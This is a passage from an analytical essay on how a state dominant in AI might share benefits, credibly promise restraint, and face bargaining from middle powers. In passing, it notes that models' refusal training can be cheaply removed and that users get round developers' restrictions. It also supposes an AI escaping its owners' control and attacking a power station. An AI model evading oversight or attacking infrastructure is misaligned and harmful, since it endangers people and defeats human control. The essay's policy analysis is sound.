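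Latham-Proença also assumes that robots will do most physical work, and he grants that his conclusion matters much less if they don't. He leaves out trade, although growth in rich countries would raise demand for minerals from poor ones. But he is probably too optimistic in assuming that every country eventually automates as fully as the leaders. Mali's income per person has fallen from about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 to about a twenty-fifth now. He also assumes that nobody tries to stop countries that are behind from catching up, as a dominant state might.

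The fifth is measured against a future in which AI arrives everywhere at once, so it does not mean that anyone becomes poorer than today. Even so, in the model each year of earlier adoption is worth $42.6 trillion, or about $7,900 for each of the 5.4 billion people in the countries concerned, whose average income is now about $4,200 a year. If AI transforms growth, a leading state could do more for outsiders by letting the technology spread than by paying to relieve extreme poverty.

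The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) also expects AI to widen the gap between countries unless governments act. It reports that 1.2 billion people used AI within three years, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But in some rich countries two people in three use it, compared with about one in twenty in many poor ones. *The Next Great Divergence* (Schellekens, 2025), by UNDP's chief economist for Asia and the Pacific, distinguishes between a gap in capability and one in vulnerability. Richer countries can use AI to improve their schools and companies sooner, and they have money to retrain people who lose their jobs. Fewer than one in five rural residents in the region can use basic spreadsheet functions, so access to a model would not be enough by itself.

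Schellekens thinks AI could add two percentage points or more to annual growth. At two points, a ten-year lag would leave incomes at about 82% of what they would have been without the lag. UNDP's warning is therefore more believable and less alarming than the growth model's main scenario.

### Money, access and control

A state can share money, access to AI or control over it. Access lets people use the systems, while control lets them decide how the systems are built or used, or keep them running when the supplier objects. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue for a right to benefit from AI, which covers money and access, but they leave aside the right to a say in how it is governed.

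Cash payments could end poverty quickly. If the dominant state paid every Kenyan the equal share of $12,000 a year, each would receive about five times what the average Kenyan produces now. After twenty years, however, many farms and factories would have closed because their workers could live on the payments, and the government might have stopped collecting most taxes. The dominant state could then get almost anything from Kenya by threatening to stop paying. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) points out that countries that plan around such benefits and then lose them can end up more vulnerable than before.

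Kenya could save part of the money, but it would need somewhere safe to keep it. In 2022 the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves because Russia had invaded Ukraine. A dominant state could freeze Kenya's savings without such a strong reason.

| What the state shares | What outsiders keep if it stops |
|---|---|
| Yearly payments | What they have saved beyond its reach, and what they have built |
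| Use of a model on its companies' computers | Nothing |
| A model they can download | The model, which soon falls behind the best |
| Chips, data centres and training for engineers | The skills, and the chips until they wear out |
| A vote or veto over how anyone uses the AI | Nothing, unless they can enforce it |

Control also has limits, because a veto doesn't pay for medicine and a strong enough state might ignore it. But a country with real control over something the leader needs can usually bargain for money, whereas a rich country can't buy control if the leader refuses to sell it. Outsiders who share republicans' objection to unchecked power would therefore give up some money for a share of control. Those who care only about welfare would take the money, but even they would want some protection against losing it.

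### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019), the best-known proposal for sharing money, suggested that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. A company would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and half of anything beyond that.

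In the paper's example, world output in 2060 is $268 trillion and one company makes a profit of $5 trillion. The company owes about $24 billion at the 1% rate and $464 billion at the 20% rate, or $488 billion in total. That is just under a tenth of its profit, or about $59 for each person alive today. The money could cover much of the cost of ending extreme poverty, but it is far less than an equal share.

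A company is more willing to promise the money early, when it will probably never have to pay. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, if a company had a 1% chance of such profits, the promise would cost it about $650 million in today's terms, which is 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to share options, which are cheap to grant but may later be worth billions.

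One objection is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and his co-authors accept that this might be better, but point out that governments mostly spend taxes at home, while the clause could send money abroad. Another objection is that companies would find ways out of the clause. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns, with anything above the cap going to its non-profit parent, but abandoned this in its restructuring of October 2025. In early 2025 Dennis and colleagues found no other company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to give away profits above a threshold. Even a company that kept its promise would need its government's permission to send the money abroad.

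### Sharing access and resources

Dennis and her co-authors consider several other ways to spread the benefits. Companies could charge less in poor countries, as Netflix and Microsoft already do. In early 2025, moderate use of a leading model through its programming interface cost about $18 a month, or 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Governments could subsidise access, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends internationally. Sharing chips, data and training would do more to make other countries independent, but these resources are useful only in combination, and about a third of people still have no reliable internet connection.

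Other papers propose new institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) describes a Frontier AI Collaborative that would acquire or build AI for groups that companies neglect. The Collaborative would mainly share access to AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) goes further and proposes a treaty under which member states would develop advanced AI together and divide the benefits. States that would otherwise be bystanders could influence what the consortium built, but the leading state would have to give up its lead to join.

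### Would sharing do more harm than good?

Companies might invest less if they had to give away more of their profits, which limits how much outsiders should want to take, as the two levies showed. But innovators have not needed to keep most of the value they create. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that American innovators kept only about 2% of the value of new technology between 1948 and 2001, while most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices. Prices fell because competitors could copy the innovators. Markets might spread AI's benefits the same way, without any special scheme, but a dominant state that prevented foreigners from catching up would remove much of that competition.

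Sharing could also make a race less likely. Suppose a country has a 30% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and competing costs it 20. Competing is worth 10 to it on average, so it would drop out if the leader reliably offered it a benefit worth 20. If it thought the leader had only a 40% chance of keeping its word, the offer would be worth 8 and the country would keep competing. Dennis and colleagues warn that if the benefit is shared technology, it can bring a follower close enough to the leader to make racing attractive again.

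The security objection to sharing AI is that a model useful to a hospital might also help someone make a biological weapon, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Outsiders have reason to take this seriously, since poor countries would be least able to cope with an attack. It is safer to let foreigners use a model only through its owner's computers, where the owner can watch for misuse. But the owner can then cut them off at any moment, so this method also leaves them most dependent. Security is no reason to withhold money, and only a weak reason to deny outsiders a say in how the leading state uses its own AI.

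### What governments agreed in New Delhi

In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in a series of international AI summits, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Ninety countries, including the United States and China, endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, as did the European Union and a UN fund for agriculture. According to the declaration, AI's promise is best realised when "its benefits are shared by humanity" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026).

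The declaration is mostly about access. Its signatories recognise the importance of making AI resources cheaper and easier to get, and they "take note" of a voluntary, non-binding charter on spreading AI more widely. They promise no money and no share in decisions about frontier AI. The declaration still has some value because both states that could become dominant accepted the principle of shared benefits, and other governments can now hold them to it in negotiations. But it gave nobody any rights, and less than four months later the United States barred all foreigners from two of its leading models.

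## What could bind a dominant state, and what can other countries do?

A state on its way to dominance can promise to leave other countries alone, but once it is dominant nobody can make it keep that promise. Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when others have reason to believe it because breaking it would be impossible or too damaging to the state that made it. Nobody yet knows how to make a commitment that would stay credible once a state has overwhelming power, though weaker promises could still help prevent a war before then. Other countries have more influence while the leading state needs their machines, money and support. A few rich democracies hold most of that influence, and they would probably have to use it soon.

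### A promise made before the power arrives

The problem resembles a two-stage game. First, the leading state promises restraint, and its rivals decide whether to believe it or attack while they still can. If they hold back, the leader gains overwhelming power and then decides whether to keep its promise. It will do so only if it would lose more than it gained by breaking the promise. Because the rivals can foresee this, they will distrust a promise that the leader would later want to break, even if the leader is sincere now.

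In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest consider how the United States might overcome this problem. They define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival, and "restraint" as choosing not to, even with AI that would make it easy. They appeal to American self-interest, since a preventive war would greatly harm the United States even if it won. China would have the same problem if it were ahead.

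They think AI makes restraint unusually hard to promise. One reason, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a state that AI has made far richer and stronger. Suppose the United States deposited $1 trillion abroad and agreed to lose it if it broke its promise of restraint. That is about 3% of its yearly output now, but it would be only about 0.03% if AI made the American economy a hundred times as large.

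The type shift problem is that a state's aims can change. An American president who sincerely intends restraint will leave office within a few years, and such power might change the intentions even of someone who stayed. Ikenberry's bargain solves neither problem, since it depends on the leading state still needing other countries' cooperation.

### What breaking the promise would cost

Patell and Guest distinguish four kinds of cost that a state could use to make its promise believable. In the table, trampling is worth 100 to an aggressive leader, and each cost is 30.

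| Kind of cost | Example | Leader's payoff if it keeps its word | Payoff if it breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public pledge, with damage to its reputation if it goes back on it | 0 | 70 |
| Sunk cost | Money it spends now to show goodwill | −30 | 70 |
| Instalment cost | Later spending that it cannot avoid | −30 | 70 |
| Reducible cost | A deposit that it gets back if it behaves | 0 | 70 |

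The aggressive leader breaks its promise in every row. Raising the loss to 120 would change its decision in the first and last rows, where breaking the promise would leave it with −20 and keeping it would leave it with 0. It would not change the decision in the other two rows, because the leader would lose the 120 either way and would still be 100 better off breaking the promise.

Spending money in advance is also a poor way to prove good intentions. An aggressive leader has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an early war, because it plans to use its dominance later, so it would be willing to pay to look harmless. In Patell and Guest's model, rivals therefore learn nothing from such spending. A large enough penalty usually doesn't reveal the leader's intentions either, but it makes even an aggressive leader act with restraint.

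The exception is an aggressive leader that might prefer to fight at once rather than leave its advantage unused, perhaps because it fears that a rival will catch up. Such a leader would refuse a penalty larger than the gain from dominance plus the losses from war, and its refusal would reveal that it is aggressive.

It is hard to see where a large enough penalty could come from. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if they profited from it, and other states could do little to a country that had outgrown them. Patell and Guest think that ruling as a tyrant would still be less attractive than being rich and admired, but they doubt that this would be enough by itself.

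### Rules for the AI itself

A state could also try to make trampling impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build only AI that was unable to trample other countries or would refuse to. A rival that could be certain of either would have no reason to fear being trampled.

AI companies write model specifications, or constitutions, that describe how they want their models to behave, and they train the models accordingly. Patell and Guest suggest adding respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter. The US government could apply this rule to the models it uses, audit any version that lacks it, and change the rule only through a public process. Officials who wanted to violate another country's sovereignty would have to remove the rule first, which would take time and might alert Congress or the press.

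That would be a useful obstacle but far from a guarantee. Users still find ways to make models do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who has a model's trained parameters can cheaply undo its training to refuse. A rival would therefore have to check that nobody had altered a copy and that no secret data centre was running an unrestricted model. The United States would have to permit these checks without giving away how its AI worked.

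Removing dangerous abilities is no easier. A model that is very good at general science can help invent a weapon that would work without the model. To prevent this, developers might have to give up a lot of harmless research too. Each generation of AI would also have to pass this restriction on to the next. A reliable way of doing that could also permanently preserve a flawed restriction, or one imposed by a tyrant.

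Even an AI that followed its rules perfectly would protect other countries only from what those rules forbade. If the rules banned invasions and coups, the dominant state could still withhold its AI or demand minerals in exchange for it. Since trampling concerns a country's survival, a state could avoid it for a century and still tell other countries what to do.

### Laws and locked weapons

Some of Patell and Guest's measures need no new technology. The US constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents have often ordered limited attacks without asking it. Patell and Guest suggest a law that would require the president to consult Congress before using force against a foreign state. The wording would matter a great deal. A 2014 bill, which never became law, covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were likely to last, more than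 a week. An attack carried out by drones and hacking software in a single afternoon would have met neither condition.

Covert operations are another gap in congressional oversight. The president normally has to inform the intelligence committees before one begins, but in extraordinary circumstances can tell only eight senior members of Congress, or inform Congress late and explain the delay. Patell and Guest would tighten these exceptions. They would also bar the Pentagon from using a special status, meant for its most secret weapons programmes, to limit what it tells Congress about weapons that come from AI. They admit that such a change might alarm rivals by suggesting that new weapons were on the way.

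These laws would help if an aggressive president took office, because the president would need more people to agree to an attack. But a later Congress could repeal them, and Congress answers to American voters, who might not object to attacking another country. China's legislature has never restrained the Communist Party's leaders like this, so domestic institutions would do even less to hold China to a promise.

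Stronger measures would take part of the decision away from the state:

- **Escrow.** A third party would hold something valuable and hand it back only if the United States behaved. AI chips might be suitable, because Americans could use them remotely while they sat in another country, whose government could destroy them if the United States trampled anyone. An aggressive America might seize the chips first, although it would then have to attack two countries at once.
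- **Active shields.** These would be weapons that could fire only after an attack. They would have to make up most of the arsenal, and their owner would be tempted to fool them into detecting an attack that had never happened. A weapon that switches itself off outside a certain area would be harder to fool, since it only needs to know where it is.
- **Automatic degradation.** A first strike would trigger the loss of the attacker's own assets, such as the power supply to its military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar structure, in which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A false alarm could be disastrous.

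Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept any of these today, and they aren't sure it should. The United States could later abandon the measures it might adopt soon, while those that would bind it require it to give up control over its own defences.

### Why doubt makes a promise easier

The discussion so far applies to a rival that is sure dominance is coming. Patell and Guest think the doubts that make preventive war less likely also mean that a promise has to achieve less.

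Suppose the rival will attack if it thinks its chance of being trampled is above 10%. If it is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage, American promises have to persuade it that the chance of being trampled is no more than 10%. But if it sees only a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, the promises need only persuade it that a United States with the advantage would have a 40% chance of trampling it, since 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 is 10%. Weak measures might be enough for that, and they might not have to last long if the rival expects to catch up within a few years.

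This is a good argument for making the promises, but it has limits. The doubts that help today would fade as the leader drew closer to dominance, which is when reassurance would matter most. The rival would also still face a 10% risk of destruction. It stays at peace because war looks worse, so the promise may prevent a war without giving much protection afterwards. The argument also gives the United States no reason to reassure countries that couldn't fight a preventive war against it, such as Paraguay.

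### Davidson's two stages

Countries that don't want to rely on promises can bargain while they still have something the leader needs. In a post for Forethought, Davidson sets out a plan for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the countries of the EU. He expects American companies to build superintelligence first, but he thinks China might beat them to it or build robots and factories faster. He argues that the United States therefore needs help from these democracies, and that they should ask for something in return.

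The first stage is to stay as strong as possible during the intelligence explosion, above all by keeping access to frontier AI. Davidson wants middle powers to insist on the same commercial terms as American companies and comparable access for their armed forces. He thinks this might be enough to keep these countries rich, because AI creates most of its value in combination with factories, workers, know-how and trusted brands, most of which are outside the United States. If several AI companies compete on price, they may keep only a small part of the gains. The argument weakens as robots replace the factories and workers.

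He suggests that middle powers could secure access by hosting data centres for American companies, buying shares in those companies, using so much AI that the companies would lose a great deal by cutting them off, and supporting American foreign policy. As a last resort, they could threaten to sell their chips and chipmaking machines to China instead. Much later, they might demand kill switches that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. This would be a version of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction that required America's consent, and it is hard to imagine an American president giving it.

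If the first stage fails, middle powers would move to the second, asking for a pause in AI development and then for a superintelligence that refuses to help any government crush them. The United States could still become as rich as it liked under this arrangement, and its citizens have little to gain from conquering a country like Belgium. In return, it would get allies who cooperated economically and didn't attack its data centres.

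Davidson himself gives the best argument against this. The refusal would bind only if Americans could not retrain the AI, switch it off, replace it with a stronger one or bomb the computers it ran on. In effect, they would have permanently handed it control of their armed forces and government. Other countries would also have to verify that Americans could not overpower the AI, which he compares to predicting "who would win this civil war". Inspectors can examine how a company trained a model, but they have no way to test whether every American general and every other AI together could defeat it.

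He thinks the realistic course is to hand over control gradually, with no clear moment when the handover becomes irreversible. Middle powers should therefore start pressing now for small commitments, such as publishing the rules that government AI follows and requiring military AI to obey international law. These requests are sensible even if the full plan is impossible. But a state that has handed over 90% of its defences to such an AI might still be able to take them back, and nobody outside the state could tell whether it could.

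### How much leverage would be worth

The value of bargaining power depends on how AI develops. Winter-Levy and his co-authors at the Carnegie Endowment build four scenarios based on the speed of progress and the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones. They call these scenarios Adopt for Advantage, Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Chokepoint World.

Chokepoint World, which combines fast progress with a large gap, is the scenario closest to national dominance. In it, the leading companies stop others from training models on their models' answers and keep their research secret. The United States also stays ahead in chips, so China falls further behind. The United States then has the motive and the means to ration its best AI. If the gap were small, a country that lost access could switch to a cheap model, and its main concern would be using it well.

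Governments have to choose a strategy before they know how AI will develop. Winter-Levy and his co-authors recommend finding a place in the AI supply chain that others can't easily replace, because this helps in almost every scenario and helps most where the danger is greatest. They cite Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s as a bet that paid off. They also note that the speed of progress and the size of the leader's advantage are linked. If progress comes from ever larger computations, it may both be fast and widen the leader's advantage.

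The best-known bottleneck is the equipment for making advanced chips. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) lists what American AI gets from Europe, Japan and South Korea: machines for printing circuits, optics, measuring instruments, wafers and fast memory. The Bennett School (2026), at Cambridge, calls absolute self-reliance "an economic fiction" and doubts that a single superpower could conquer such a complicated system. That is a fair description of the present, though AI might change it.

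This leverage would be hard to use. A Dutch ban on exporting the machines would work slowly, but the United States could retaliate the same day with tariffs or by withholding intelligence, and Europe depends on American help in the war in Ukraine. American rules already cover some chipmaking equipment that other countries build with American technology, so the United States might also be able to block sales to China. A threat, like a promise, is credible only if carrying it out would still make sense when the time came.

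Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* adds that leverage may work only once, because the threatened side will start looking for other suppliers. Brookings thinks middle powers shouldn't use their bottlenecks as pressure, since this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It suggests they instead make the mutual dependence more visible and better organised, and rely on both sides to see the danger. Leicht, in *The Awareness Gap*, calls export controls on the Dutch machines an "appealing desperation move" for countries that want to slow AI down. Governments should probably carry out such a threat only in an emergency, but being able to do so may still discourage the United States from cutting them off.

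The strategy of being useful to American companies also has critics. Caffarra (2026), in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that Europe would only become more captive if it staked its industry on integration with American AI laboratories. The danger is real, since each factory that runs on an American model gives the model's owner more power. Davidson's suggestion of buying shares also has a weakness, because shareholders abroad, such as those in Abu Dhabi, have no legal authority over the company. The Atlantic Council's *The new non-alignment* (2026) reports that sovereign wealth funds in the Gulf put more than $23 billion into AI and digital infrastructure in 2025, but it also observes that whoever has legal authority over a company has authority over its models everywhere.

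### Turning to China

Davidson considers China the only serious alternative supplier of frontier AI. A middle power that could credibly turn to China would have a much better chance of keeping its access to American AI. China is also competing for partners. According to Brookings, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Kazakhstan joined both this organization and Pax Silica, an American-led group that works on secure AI supply chains.

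Washington may not tolerate this for long. Reuters saw a draft State Department letter telling partner governments that they could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with America's. It isn't clear whether the department has sent the letter. Brookings points out that the draft never mentions China, so its wording could also rule out an independent group such as one formed by Germany, Japan and South Korea.

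Threatening to change sides is more useful than doing it. If Europe supplied China with its best machines, it might help China become dominant, and would then depend on a government it has less reason to trust. Hindustan Times' *Digital swing states* suggests a milder version, in which countries such as India, France and Japan pool their resources and threaten to switch to open-weight models or chip designs that America doesn't control. This threat is more believable because it doesn't require anyone to join a rival bloc. It is also weaker, and would weaken further if the gap between the best and the cheap systems grew.

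### A frontier project for $500 billion

Middle powers could try to build their own frontier AI. In *The Moonshot*, written just after the June cut-off, Leicht (2026) estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, but warns that his figures could be off by a lot.

| Item | Cost (billions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| About 3 million advanced chips, and data centres for them | 275–300 |
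| Payments and subsidies to keep voters and industries on side | 80 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Rented chips and government supercomputers until the data centres are ready | 25 |
| Electricity | 13 |
| Access to American AI coding agents | 3 |
| Total | 486–511 |

Leicht thinks the most likely members are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend so much on American protection. The project would cost the first three roughly half a percent of their combined output each year, which they could afford. But Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026 alone, mostly in AI infrastructure. Leicht said in an interview with Reed (2026) that every six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the project's cost.

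America would be the greater obstacle, because the project would need American chips, and at first American coding agents, to compete with America. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which the coalition would stop exporting the machines and materials that American AI depends on if the United States blocked the chips. The threat would also give Nvidia, the main American designer of AI chips, a strong interest in lobbying for the project. But if the coalition used its best leverage to protect the project, it could not also use it to bargain for access.

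Leicht rejects the compromise of a cheaper company that stays a few months behind the leaders. If the United States withholds its best AI and that AI is decisive, he argues, being second doesn't help, and the follower loses access to the models it learns from. If the United States keeps selling its AI, other countries can buy it. He allows that such followers have some uses, such as weakening American companies' bargaining position. But his two scenarios leave out the cases in between. For example, a hospital in June 2026 would have found a model six months behind very useful.

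He concludes that governments will probably not do it, because no treasury would risk so much on a speculative technology without a clear way to earn the money back. The blogger guywj, in *The Future's Not Set*, praises the essay but worries that it could become an argument for doing nothing. Others are more hopeful. The Oxford paper *blueprint for multinational ai development* (2025) argues that such countries could probably assemble enough computing power to produce frontier models in the next few years, though keeping up would take much more investment. ECFR's *Capability club* proposes that they bet on new approaches to AI that might need less money. Leicht thinks this is unlikely to work, since a laboratory with more chips would probably find any new approach first.

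If the coalition succeeded, it would become a third source of frontier AI. That would make it harder for the United States or China to become dominant, and countries outside the coalition could buy from it. But the coalition would also be another competitor in the race, with the same temptation to neglect safety.

### Keeping some choice

Brookings proposes a more modest goal, keeping dependence from turning into subordination. Under its approach, which it calls modular sovereignty, countries would share expensive resources such as large training runs and data centres, but each would keep control of how it uses the results. They would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and other systems where buyers care who controls the technology as well as what it costs. American companies are less established in these areas than in chatbots, though China is strong in robotics and installed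 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024.

The most practical part of the proposal is public purchasing. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, while the EU's planned AI data centres would get at most €10 billion of public money. If governments promised part of this purchasing to companies from the coalition, the companies could borrow against the contracts, as Airbus did with its first orders. Brookings contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had many members and a standards association but little capital and no product that anyone was responsible for.

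The plan would still leave countries dependent on others. Noetra, a Japanese venture that Brookings considers a promising start, intends to run on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Gupta (2026) argues in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* that countries can change how much they depend on others by aligning with a superpower, buying from several suppliers or building their own systems, but that none of these options ends the dependence.

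It is also slow. Noetra expects its model for robots around 2030, and the first of the EU's new data centres should open around mid-2028. If AI progress stays gradual, they may arrive soon enough to make another cut-off much less harmful. In an intelligence explosion, they would probably arrive too late. A well-protected hospital network also does little to deter a state with a decisive military advantage.

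### Shared control

The countries that matter most could also agree to develop advanced AI together. An international project that included the United States would make much of this bargaining unnecessary, because no single government would control the result. Patell and Guest note that several states acting together may be able to bind themselves more firmly than one could alone, for example by holding each other's chips.

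A joint project that includes the leader is hard to start because the leader would have to join while it was still ahead. Projects without the leader are easier to start, but they mostly benefit countries that have something to contribute. Brookings would give members rights in proportion to contributions such as money, technology, energy or data. Leicht would let other countries buy guaranteed access at a tier below the founders, without a full vote. These rules make sense for holding a coalition together, but they would leave Malawi as much an outsider to the coalition's AI as it is to America's.

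Axios reported that after Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the US government announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents. Trump mentioned joint guardrails in November but added no details. The incident channel could be valuable by itself. If an AI system escaped its owners' control and attacked a Chinese power station, a quick and believable explanation might stop China from treating it as an American attack.

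The two states could also use the dialogue to exchange the kinds of promise that Patell and Guest describe, and repeated meetings would show each side whether the other's aims were changing. But the two leaders can talk to each other without giving anything up, and neither state has publicly accepted a limit on its own AI as a result of the talks. Even a successful agreement might protect only those two states, since they could promise not to trample each other without promising the same to other countries.

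### Countries with no chips, capital or bombs

Most countries lack what gives middle powers their leverage. Some have minerals or cheap electricity for data centres, which Stanford FSI counts as sources of leverage, and a large population can be an attractive market. As long as the United States and China compete, even a small country can ask for something in return for its mineral rights or its support at the United Nations. Because that competition may end, the country should ask for things that would outlast it, such as training, power stations and models it can download.

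These countries would gain least from the most ambitious schemes. They could not afford a share in a frontier project, and they would be poor hosts for a deposit of American chips because the host must be able to destroy the chips before the United States can seize them. A stable balance between the United States and China would help them more, but they have little influence over whether it lasts.

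Rules for AI might help countries with little bargaining power, because a rule can protect people who had no part in negotiating it. If Germany and Japan persuaded the United States to build military AI that refuses to overthrow foreign governments, it would take almost no extra effort to make the rule cover every member of the United Nations instead of only American allies. Niger would then have the same formal protection as Germany, but it would still depend on Germany to object if the United States removed Niger from the rule.
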